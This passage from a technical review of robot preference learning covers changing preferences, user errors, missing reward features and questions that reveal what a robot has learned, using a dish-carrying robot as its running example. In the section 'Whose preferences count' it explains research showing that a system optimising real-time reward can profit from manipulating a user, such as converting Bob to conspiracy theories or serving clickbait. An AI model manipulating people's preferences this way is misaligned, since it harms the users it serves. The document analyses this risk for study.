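Every rating makes A larger and so reduces σ for similar responses. In the standard method σ never grows back between updates of the network, so the system stays confident even if the user changes. PEARL adds a second step. It keeps a running average, ε, of how wrong its predictions for each user have been. When a new error is larger than that average (and ε is above 0.05), it raises the uncertainty again:

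A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η (r − r̂)² g gᵀ

Here r is the actual rating, r̂ the predicted one, and η a small constant. The uncertainty increases only in the direction of g and is capped at its starting level. In a dish robot that worked this way, a surprising answer about height would make the robot less sure about height but not about stacking. PEARL also tries uncertain responses more often for users with a high ε.

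The argument for selective forgetting is that it saves relearning. If five of the 128 dimensions have changed, a method that forgets uniformly has to add about 25 times as much total uncertainty as a selective one to refresh those five. This assumes that uncertainty starts out roughly even across dimensions.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They trained the network on part of the data, then simulated a change in preferences by reversing some users' ratings, so that those users' favourite responses became their least favourite. In a separate test of gradual change, they reversed the ratings of 75% of users over three passes through the data. The scores below are average ratings after ten passes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

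| Simulated change | PEARL | PEARL without selective forgetting | Always choosing the best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of users, sudden | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| 50% of users, sudden | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| 75% of users, sudden | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| 75% of users, gradual | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.605 |

Choosing responses at random scored about 0.54. When half the users changed, sliding windows did little better, scoring 0.560 at most. Discounting scored 0.581 or 0.614, depending on the rate, and restarting scored 0.621. When no users changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the method that always chose the best prediction scored 0.684, so being ready to forget old data lowered the score only slightly.

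The results support selective forgetting after large, sudden changes. With mild or gradual change, it added only 0.002, and most of PEARL's lead came from trying uncertain responses more often. The prediction-error trigger also contributed little, since a version that raised the uncertainty after every rating scored 0.637, against 0.641 with the trigger. The simulated change affected only some users, but it reversed everything they liked, as if the dish user had changed their mind about height and stacking at once. The method is motivated by partial changes, in which a user keeps some of their preferences.

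The ten passes repeat the same interactions, only about three per user. On the first pass, PEARL had no significant lead when half the users changed, and it trailed by 0.013 when a quarter did. A household robot can't ask its user the same few questions ten times, so the first pass is probably a better guide to what the robot would gain from PEARL.

### When well-chosen questions stop helping

Keswani and colleagues tested how a change in preferences affects learners that have no way to discount old answers. Their simulated people answered up to 50 comparisons and changed their weights once, after about 10, 20 or 30 of them. The researchers compared the same random, Bayesian and boundary-based learners as in their noise simulations. All three fitted their final estimate to every answer so far, including those from before the change.

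Some simulated people simplified their preferences to a single feature, either the one that had mattered most to them or one picked at random. Others began with one feature and later considered all the features. The rest switched to new random weights.

Before the change, both active learners were always more accurate than random questioning. Afterwards, their accuracy relative to random questioning depended on the number of features and the time of the change. With five features and an early change to the single most important one, the Bayesian learner overtook random questioning again within about 10 comparisons. With five features and entirely new weights, it took up to 20. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active learners often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. They recovered least well when the weights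 were entirely new.

Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the active learners' dependence on earlier answers. An active learner chooses each question using its current estimate of the user's preferences, so an outdated estimate leads to outdated questions. A robot that has settled on a height and moved on to fine details of stacking will keep asking about stacking even as the user changes their mind about height. A robot that asks random questions will still ask about height by chance. The simulations do not show how the active learners would have done with a switch probability or discounting, which would have made them less sure of the old answers.

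### Changes that users mention but do not explain

People often mention a change in their circumstances without saying how it affects their preferences. A user may say that they have bought unbreakable plates but not how high the robot should now carry them. *HorizonBench* tests whether language models can infer such effects. In its example, a user who likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct advice.

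The benchmark contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of generated conversation. At certain points, a life event changes some of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences, although later conversations sometimes reveal them. The model then has to choose which of five responses suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses fits the old preference.

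All 25 models that Li and colleagues tested chose the outdated option in more than a quarter of their errors, the share expected if errors fell evenly across the four wrong options. The difference was statistically significant for 23 of them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, but the benchmark is harder than a random sample of questions because it includes only those that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history.

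Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so losing track of details in a long history does not seem to explain their errors. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. They could therefore use the new preference once they had it, but did not work it out from the event. Search and memory tools did not solve the problem either, because the new preference is never stated in the conversation about the event.

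A model can't always infer a new preference from an event, since someone with unbreakable plates may still want them carried low. That could explain why a model fails to pick the right answer, but not why its wrong answers tend to be the outdated one. A robot in the same position can treat the remark as a reason to lower its confidence and ask about height again, without having to guess the new preference.

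### People who are still finding out

A new user may pick the low motion, watch the arm knock over a glass, and pick the high motion from then on. A robot that assumes fixed preferences treats these choices as contradictory, while one that allows for a switch infers that the user's preference has changed. But the user may have wanted to avoid breakages all along and only now learned which height does that.

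*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that someone who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than an expert does. In its example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but the outcomes are sometimes swapped. In the extreme case, they are swapped half the time, so the choice of action makes no difference. Someone who knows this chooses at random, and an observer learns nothing about which fruit they like. Someone who doesn't know this tends to repeat an action that gave them an apple if they like apples, and to avoid it if they prefer bananas, so the observer can learn about their preference from how their behaviour changes.

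This works only if the observer models the person as learning. Giles and Chan simulated a learner moving around a small grid with two rewarded squares, and gave the observer 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4%. When the observer wrongly assumed that the learner's behaviour was stable, the probability it assigned to the true reward function was still barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. When it modelled the learning but got one detail of the learning process wrong, it did much better in most cases, often reaching 20% or more. So a rough model of learning may be enough, although the learners and the task were simple simulations.

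The stable model did worst on the earliest demonstrations and improved as the learner settled down. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common experimental practice of letting people get used to a task before recording what they do. A dish robot could likewise demonstrate both heights a few times before treating any answer as evidence.

How much a robot can learn from a person who is still learning what they like depends on how that person learns. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who sees the person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed the results. They first assume only that the person improves, meaning that their average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, the observer can then do well by predicting that the person's last choice is the best one. If the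 person's total loss over T choices is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T), where the extra 1 covers the first prediction.

But no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function from this kind of learner. Someone who settles on their favourite option may never show how they would rank the others. The dish robot might therefore learn the best motion for today's table, but not which alternative is best when a tall vase rules that motion out.

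The alternative assumption is that the person's idea of what they like becomes accurate over time, while their choices still follow the softmax model. Such a person sometimes picks second-best options, so the observer can infer each option's reward, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks. But the calculation uses β, so an observer who is wrong about the person's reliability will also be wrong about the sizes of the rewards. Both results assume that the person eventually learns what they like.

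### Whose preferences count

Every method in this section tries to track what the user wants now. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether that is the right target when the system can influence what the user wants. They assume that the system knows a person's preferences at every moment and how its own actions will change them, so the difficulty they raise does not come from uncertainty.

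Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set Θ of conditions the person might be in, which covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each condition θ comes with its own reward function R_θ. An action can change both the state of the world and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = probability that action a leads from state s and condition θ to s′ and θ′

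If one course of action is best according to every condition the person could reach, the system should take it. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that someone has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use. Two options are to judge each step by the preferences the person has at that step, or to judge every step by the preferences they started with:

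real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The real-time version can reward manipulation, even though it sounds respectful. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first step scores −100 because he dislikes them, but they turn him into a believer, so every later step scores +100. The total is positive by the third step, so the best plan is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

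Judging by the initial preferences avoids rewarding the system for that conversion, but can hold people to what they once wanted. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 units of reward per step by his new preferences.

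Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each:

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Those they have at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
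| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve, and can still influence them |
| Current ones, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Limits the system's abilities, and still allows some influence |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
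| All of them, with none worse off than under inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Looking only one step ahead stops a household robot from converting Bob, since a plan to change someone usually takes time to work. But a recommender system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the user's trust later. A system that looked further ahead would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

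The last row of the table is their proposal, ParetoUD. It permits an action plan only if the plan scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then rules out any plan if another permitted plan scores higher under some of these reward functions and no lower under the rest. For Bob, the only remaining plan is to leave him alone. The rule needs a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a system people already rely on.

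The examples are toy problems that show each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same numbers with a different story can make the influence look welcome. A system that persuades someone to exercise might fit the pattern of Bob's case, with early discomfort and later approval. The mathematics alone therefore cannot determine which influence is acceptable.

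The dish robot faces a mild version of the problem. If it learns once and never updates, it serves the user's initial preferences. If it discounts old answers, it serves the current preferences, including any that its own habits have produced. ParetoUD would allow either, because a user who wants the dishes low now and high a year later would presumably, at both times, rather have them put away at the wrong height than left on the table. The designer still has to choose which preferences to follow.

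## Telling a mistake from a change or a missing consideration

Suppose the robot has learned that the user wants dishes carried low, and the user then picks the high motion. If the user made a mistake, the robot should give the pick little weight and keep what it has learned. If the user has changed their mind, the robot should forget its old evidence about height. But the user may also care about something the reward function leaves out, such as whether there are glasses on the table. Then the old answers and the new one are all correct, and discounting or forgetting any of them would lose good evidence, so the robot needs to add the missing feature to its reward function.

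In the log below, one user chooses 14 times between a low and a high motion. The robot's camera records whether there are glasses on the table, but the robot's reward function uses only height and stacking distance.

| Answer | Day | Table | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | clear | low |
| 2 | 2 | clear | low |
| 3 | 3 | glasses | high |
| 4 | 4 | clear | low |
| 5 | 5 | clear | high |
| 6 | 5 (repeat) | clear | low |
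| 7 | 8 | glasses | high |
| 8 | 9 | clear | low |
| 9 | 10 | glasses | high |
| 10 | 11 | clear | low |
| 11 | 15 | clear | high |
| 12 | 16 | clear | high |
| 13 | 17 | clear | high |
| 14 | 18 | glasses | high |

All three causes affect the user's answers here. The user at first wanted dishes carried low over a clear table and high over glasses. They pressed the wrong button on day 5, and after buying unbreakable plates on day 14, they wanted every dish carried high. The robot has none of this information. If it assumes a fixed preference and a 10% error rate, it calculates odds of 81 to 1 for "low" after ten answers and 81 to 1 for "high" after all 14.

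### Comparing predictions with answers

The first check is whether the user contradicts the robot more often than its model predicts. If the user wants the dishes low and errs 10% of the time, the robot should see about one high pick in the first ten answers, but it sees four. The chance of four or more is 1.3%, which is good reason to doubt the model, even though the robot's stated confidence is 98.78%. The check is weaker with fewer answers, since about 8% of users who fit the model exactly would make two or more wrong picks in their first five.

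A failed calibration check doesn't show what is wrong with the robot's model. The user might err more often than the model assumes. A robot can also pass the check while its model is missing something, because errors in different situations can cancel out. Suppose two robots predict the same ten answers. One gives "low" a 60% chance every time, and six of the ten answers are "low". The other gives "low" 90% over a clear table and "high" 90% over glasses, and is right nine times out of ten. Both are perfectly calibrated on these answers, but only the second takes the glasses into account. The Brier score, which also rewards predictions for being informative, is 0.24 for the first robot and 0.09 for the second (lower is better). A robot should therefore check its calibration separately for each situation it can recognise.

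The same caution applies to calibration tests of more complex reward functions. Zhou and Biyik represent the reward with a neural network, which has too many weights to calculate the belief exactly. They restrict the belief to a few directions in which the weights can vary, and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for non-linear models. They report that their method's calibration matches or beats that of four other Bayesian methods for neural networks. But an average over all answers could still hide situations where the network is regularly wrong.

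### Asking the same question again

Next, the robot can repeat a question that got a surprising answer. After the user picks high on day 5, the robot asks again at once, and the user picks low. The user is unlikely to have changed their mind twice within a minute, so one of the two picks was probably a slip, and the earlier answers suggest it was the high one.

People often contradict themselves when asked the same question again, at least on hard questions. In the kidney-allocation experiments described earlier, from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), six of the 60 pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients left to right and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

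In the second study, participants gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time on the three controversial pairs and at least 99% of the time on the three uncontroversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Wrong button presses explain little of this variation, since participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste does not seem to explain it either, since people took longer over their unusual answers (13.7 seconds on average for one pair, against 9.1 for their usual answers).

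The results fit better with participants making errors on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and used the weights to score the patients. On controversial pairs, participants were more consistent when their own weights put the two patients' scores further apart (rank correlation 0.54), as the softmax model predicts.

Newer studies find inconsistency in other settings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses from language models and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices marked as only "slightly better" were less consistent, so the researchers left them out when testing their models. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, would give the same answer twice about 76%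 of the time. The sample is too small to show whether the difference between 68% and 76% is real.

Repetition alone cannot show whether people erred or changed their minds. Let e be the chance of a wrong pick and c the chance that the preference switched between the two answers. If errors are independent, then

P(the two answers differ) = 2e(1 − e) + c(1 − 2e)²

If each comparison in the 2026 study is treated as a simple choice between two options, the answers differed 32% of the time. An error rate of 20% with no changes of mind would produce that figure, but so would an error rate of 10% if 22% of preferences switched within three days.

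Timing helps to separate mistakes from changes. If the robot repeats a question within minutes, c is close to zero, so the disagreements measure e. Once e is known, repeats days later can be used to estimate c. Boerstler and colleagues showed each of the six pairs twice per session in their second study, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later study of transplant decisions, has the same design. The method assumes that errors are independent, but a user who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, and one who misreads the question may misread it both times.

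Comparing whole sets of answers has the same problem. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, on average, and models of different people on 73%. Models of a simulated person who always followed the same rules agreed on 89%, so small samples explain part of the disagreement. The remaining nine points could come from changes in people's priorities between sessions, but the simulated person never made a mistake, so mistakes could also explain some of the gap.

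Researchers who look at individual cases may find few real changes in preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which the same person had rated an identical language-model response more than once. One person scored the same response 87 one time and 54 another. The paper attributes only one of the inconsistencies (2%) to genuine preference instability. It also notes that most datasets of this kind don't allow this check because people rarely rate the same response twice.

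### Looking for a pattern in the surprises

The robot can then look at when and where the surprises occur. An isolated surprise suggests that the person made a mistake, while surprises that begin on a certain date and continue suggest that the person's preferences have changed. If surprises recur only in certain situations, the robot's model is probably missing a feature.

In the log, the pick on day 5 is the only high one among the early answers for a clear table, while the high picks from day 15 onwards persist. If the robot counts only the clear-table answers and allows a 2% chance of a switch, as before, a slip is still the better explanation after answer 11. After answer 12 the robot should lean towards a change, and after answer 13 it can be fairly sure of one.

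The three high picks on days 3, 8 and 10 all happened when there were glasses on the table. By the same arithmetic as for three low picks in a row, they favour, by 729 to 1, a user who wants high when there are glasses over a user who always wants low.

That ratio overstates the evidence if the robot searched through many details before it settled on the glasses. Suppose it also records things like the weather and whether the radio is on. An irrelevant detail present for three of the first ten answers has a one in 30 chance of coinciding only with high picks. With 30 such details, the robot should expect one false match. It can test the match by asking two questions on the same day, one before the user clears the glasses away and one after. It has to do this before day 15, because from then on the user picks high in both situations and the answers no longer show whether the glasses matter.

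Once the robot is satisfied that the glasses matter, adding "glasses on the table" as a separate term does not help. Both motions in a comparison pass over the same table, so the term cancels out of the reward difference. The feature has to change the weight on height:

R(ξ) = θ_height × height + θ_glasses × height × glasses + θ_stack × stacking distance

Here "glasses" is 1 if there are glasses on the table and 0 otherwise. With θ_height at −1 and θ_glasses at +2, the robot prefers to be low when the table is clear and high when there are glasses on it.

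Even a good log leaves some ambiguity. The user may have had a reason for the high pick on day 5 that the camera did not record. The change on day 15 could also come from a feature missing from the robot's model. Perhaps the user always wanted fragile dishes low and unbreakable ones high, and only the plates changed. The two explanations make the same predictions until the old plates come out again. A robot that had forgotten the early answers would then carry the old plates high, whereas one with a feature for fragility would carry them low. A robot can find such a pattern only in things it records, so it may have to ask the user what was different.

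### Inferring reliability together with the reward

A robot can do part of this diagnosis as it learns. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) treats β as a measure of how well the robot's features explain what the person does. Besides inferring which of its reward functions is right, as an ordinary Bayesian learner does, the robot can then estimate whether any of them is right.

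For demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole motion, their model is the softmax formula with many alternatives. They write it with costs, which are negative rewards. Written with rewards, it is

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β R_θ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R_θ(ξ′))

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β)

The sum is over 1,500 sample motions ξ′. The robot keeps a joint belief over 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. It fixes the length of each weight vector at 1, because otherwise it could not tell a large β from large weights.

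Suppose a demonstration scores poorly under all 19 sets of weights. It is very unlikely if β is high, because the person would then be expected to choose one of the best motions, whereas almost any motion could occur if β is low. The robot therefore shifts its belief towards low β, whatever the weights. At β = 0, every set of weights gives the demonstration the same probability, and the robot learns nothing from it about the weights. If the most likely β falls below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for help, or ignore the input.

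The robot needs several answers to detect the problem through low reliability, because some reward function will favour whichever motion the person picks in a single comparison. For the dish log, the fixed preference that fits best is "high", which counts six of the 14 answers as wrong. The best-fitting value of β times the reward difference is then ln(8/6), or 0.29, instead of the assumed 2.2. Each answer multiplies the odds by 1.33 instead of 9, and the robot's confidence in "high" is 64% instead of 98.78%. If the robot allows for both the glasses and the change on day 15, only one answer counts as wrong and the value rises to ln 13, or about 2.6.

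Bobu and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with high reliability. The most likely β was 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. When participants kept the cup away from their own body, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

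The other two tests exposed weaknesses. From a different starting position, some of the motions that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot concluded with high reliability that the person cared about the laptop. In the last test, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but the best motion by that measure moves the cup down to the table at once, and most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration looked noisy and gave no clear result, but all 12 together identified the right weights.

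### Learning less from unexplained pushes

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the effort that the robot's features leave unexplained:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the measured features by the same amount, k is the dimension of the push, and λ is the model's weight on effort. If the robot measures only height and the person pushes straight down, u is close to u* and β̂ is large. If the person tilts the cup upright and happens to lower it slightly, a much smaller push would have produced the same change in height, so β̂ is small.

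The robot then adjusts its weights in proportion to p, its estimated probability that the measured features explain the push:

new θ = old θ + α × p × (change in features)

When p = 1, this is the standard update with step size α, and when p = 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. To relate β̂ to p, the researchers used pushes from 12 other people. They had told these people what to correct, so they could label each push as explained or unexplained. β̂ was significantly higher for the explained pushes (p-value 0.0017).

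Another 12 people then corrected the robot in four tasks. In two, it carried a cup too high, and in the other two, it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each kind. When the feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower regret than a method with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, so the caution did not noticeably slow its learning.

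Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as the robot changing things it already did correctly. But they did not rate the new method significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle avoids learning something false about height but still holds the cup at the wrong angle. The samples were small, and the researchers told participants what to teach, so the study did not test how the method handles people's own preferences.

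Low reliability (a low β) is hard to interpret as a warning, mainly because it has several possible causes. The person may be careless, may be careful but concerned about something the robot doesn't measure, or may have changed their preferences. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, and they leave changing preferences to future work. Ignoring the input is reasonable if the person is careless, but if a feature is missing, the robot would be ignoring someone who is right.

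### When more answers make the robot worse

A robot that does not look for missing features can get worse as it collects more answers. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) tested DemPref, Bıyık and colleagues' method, which starts from demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons. They simulated 500 people who differed in how much they cared about a robot arm's height above the table and its distance from a bowl and a ball. Each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons.

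DemPref outperformed the alternatives when it had all three features. In other trials, Mehta and Losey removed one feature at a time and averaged the results. DemPref's regret then rose as the simulated people answered more comparisons. Mehta and Losey explain that the robot interpreted answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. The simulated people's choices were noisy but generally followed their true preferences, so regret rose even without unusually careless users.

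In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, as the number of missing features grew, learners became less accurate and active learning had less of an advantage over random questioning after 30 comparisons. The learners were also less accurate when the simulated people used more interactions between features, as the dish user does with height and glasses.

Mehta and Losey avoid relying on a fixed list of features by training three neural networks to score the robot's states directly. In the test with 500 simulated people, this method had lower regret than DemPref when DemPref was missing a feature, but higher regret when DemPref had all three. They found a similar trade-off with demonstrations and corrections from ten simulated people. When a standard feature-based method was missing one feature, the networks were better at avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright, but not significantly better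 at staying close to the table. When the standard method had every feature, it did better on the cup task and about equally well on the other two.

A more flexible reward function can also make errors harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that it may contain some hypothesis that explains almost any single input, including a slip. The robot then needs more answers from more varied situations before it can rule that hypothesis out. The dish robot, for example, would have to ask about height with and without glasses on the table, and with different kinds of plates, even when it is already confident of the answer.

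## Choosing questions that show what the robot has learned

So far, the robot has had to find its own errors. The user could help, since they know how they want the dishes carried, but first they need to know roughly what the robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues, who devised the dish example, propose that the robot show them this through the questions it asks.

Suppose the robot knows that the user wants the dishes stacked but not how high to carry them. In one illustration, a robot that maximises information gain offers one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The robot learns about height from the answer, but the user sees both features vary and wrongly concludes that the robot has not yet learned about stacking. If both motions stacked the dishes, the user could see that only the height was in doubt.

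Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, call this implicit communication, because the person works out what the robot has learned from the motions it shows. Explicit communication uses a separate signal, such as a screen that highlights the places the robot has learned to reach.

### Summarising the learned behaviour

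The robot's belief covers a continuous range of weight vectors, which is too much to show anyone. Habibian and colleagues therefore summarise it by the behaviour it leads to. For each weight vector θ drawn from its belief, the robot finds the motion ξ_θ that scores best. It then calculates the mean and spread (standard deviation) of each feature across these motions:

μ = mean of f(ξ_θ), σ = standard deviation of f(ξ_θ), z = (μ, σ)

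The means describe what the robot would do if it started work now, and the spreads show which features it is unsure about.

Suppose height runs from 0 at the table to 1 at the top of the arm's reach, and a stacking distance of 0 means the dish lands on the stack. The best motion has a height of 0.2 for a user who prefers low motions and 0.8 for a user who prefers high ones, and both motions stack the dishes. When the robot considers the two preferences equally likely, z has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0 for stacking distance, and a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3 for height. Habibian and colleagues use the same numbers in their illustration.

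After three low picks, the mean height is 0.20 and the spread is 0.02. If the user had picked high three times by mistake, the mean would be 0.80 and the spread would still be 0.02. The spread only measures how sure the robot is, so the user would have to recognise the error from the mean.

### How people read a question

To choose questions that convey z, the robot needs a model of what people infer from them. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect the options in a question to resemble the learned behaviour. If μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and spread of each feature across the options in question Q, then

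P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

The expression between the double bars, once squared, is the sum of the squared differences between the question's numbers and the robot's. Suppose the robot that is unsure only about height asks a question in which it stacks the dishes in both options, at heights 0.2 and 0.8. The question's means and spreads match those in z exactly, so it scores exp(0) = 1. If the stacking distance also varies, from 0 in one option to 1 in the other, its mean and spread are both 0.5 instead of 0. The squared differences then add up to 0.5, and the score falls to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

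The person's belief about what the robot has learned follows from Bayes' rule, with one factor for each question they remember:

b_H(z) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁ | z) × … × P(Q_k | z)

Suppose the user initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be unsure about height alone or about both height and stacking. One question in which both options stack the dishes raises the probability of "height alone" to 62%, and three such questions raise it to 82%. Three questions that also vary the stacking distance lower it to 18%.

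The model assumes that people remember only the last k questions and treat the robot's knowledge as constant over that period, as if their own answers had not changed it. The model is also sensitive to units. If height ran from 0 to 10, differences in height would outweigh differences in stacking distance, so designers have to put the features on comparable scales.

### Combining the two aims

A revealing question is chosen to maximise b_H(z\*), the person's belief in the correct summary z\*, but the robot may learn nothing from the answer. In one example from Habibian and colleagues, the user chooses between a motion that starts low and ends high and one that starts high and ends low. The user can see that the robot is unsure about height, but both motions have the same average height, so the robot cannot learn from either choice which height the user prefers.

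Their combined rule adds the revealing value to the information gain:

chosen question = the Q that maximises [information gain + λ × b_H(z\*)]

The coefficient λ (lambda) sets the balance. At λ = 0 the robot only gathers information, and at very large values it only reveals what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1.

The table applies the rule to the dish robot, which can either ask about height, with options at 0.2 and 0.8, or show the low motion twice. For simplicity, the table uses the reading score from the last formula in place of the person's full belief.

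| Low picks so far | Value of asking about height | Value of showing the low motion twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 + 1.00 = 1.53 | 0 + 0.84 = 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.21 + 0.93 = 1.14 | 0 + 0.96 = 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.03 + 0.87 = 0.90 | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 + 0.85 = 0.85 | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 |

At first, the height question is more informative and more revealing. After the user picks low twice, the robot gains more by showing the user what it has learned.

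Habibian and colleagues prove a general version of this as Proposition 1. If the user has fixed preferences and always picks the option that suits them best, a robot that follows the combined rule converges towards asking purely revealing questions, because the information gain shrinks towards zero and leaves only the revealing term. A robot with no uncertainty left shows motions that exactly match its learned behaviour.

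### When the proposition's assumptions fail

Information gain also vanishes when the robot is confident in a wrong belief. If the user picks high twice by mistake, the values in the table stay the same, except that the robot now shows the high motion twice. Its question can therefore show the user its mistake. In the 2022 journal version of the paper, Habibian and colleagues acknowledge that a confident robot may be wrong because the user answered incorrectly or their preferences changed, and give this as a reason to ask revealing questions.

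If the user answers at random, the robot may not settle into showing what it has learned, because the height question becomes more valuable again whenever its odds return to nearly even.

A robot that assumes preferences are fixed will keep showing the low motion even after the user has bought unbreakable plates. A robot that allows for the 2% chance of a switch from the earlier example would alternate between showing and asking. When it is most confident in "low", it shows the low motion twice, which gives it no information about height. By the next question, its doubt about "low" has grown to about 4%, enough to make the height question worth asking again.

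A missing feature is harder to expose. The user sees how the robot would carry the current dish over the current table. If the table is clear, two low motions look right, and the user can't tell that the robot would also stay low over glasses.

### Whether people read the questions correctly

Habibian and colleagues first tested their reading model in an online survey of 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants watched videos of a robot arm that was learning how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. They saw six sets of three revealing questions. In three sets the robot was unsure only about height, and in the other three about both height and distance from the ball. Participants were not told which sets were which. After each set, they rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

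When the robot was unsure only about height, participants gave height an average of about 2.7, compared with 4.67 for the ball and 4.15 for the bowl. When it was unsure about both height and the ball, those two each averaged about 2.2 and the bowl about 3.6. The differences between features the robot knew and those it did not were statistically significant (p < .001). However, the survey included only questions the robot had chosen to be easy to read, so it did not show whether people learn less from other kinds of questions.

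A second survey, also of 50 people, compared questions that varied height and the ball at the same time with questions that varied them one at a time. The ratings did not differ significantly (p = .66). Habibian and colleagues expect that varying everything at once might stop working with more than three preferences.

They then compared four ways of choosing questions, using 100 simulated users who each answered 20 questions. These are the results for the simulated robot arm. "Misunderstanding" is the gap between what the robot had learned and what the simulated user thought it had learned, and "Unsure" is the share of "I don't know" answers.

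| How the robot chose questions | Misunderstanding | Regret | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Information gain only | 0.73 | under 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing value only | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Both combined | 0.39 | under 0.01 | 33% |

The combined rule did about as well as the better specialist on both misunderstanding and regret. Information gain alone left users no better informed about the robot than random questions did. By the end, the combined questions were not significantly easier to answer than the information-gain ones (33% versus 30%).

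Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced misunderstanding from 0.39 to 0.33 but increased regret from 0.001 to 0.008. A λ of 100 raised regret further, to 0.020, without improving understanding. Simulated users who remembered only the latest question never improved their understanding of the robot, while those who remembered three questions did about as well as users of the purely revealing robot.

These simulated users interpreted questions using the same formula the robot used to choose them. The results therefore show that one question can serve both aims if people interpret it using that formula. The researchers ran an in-person study to test whether real people do.

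### Teaching a real robot

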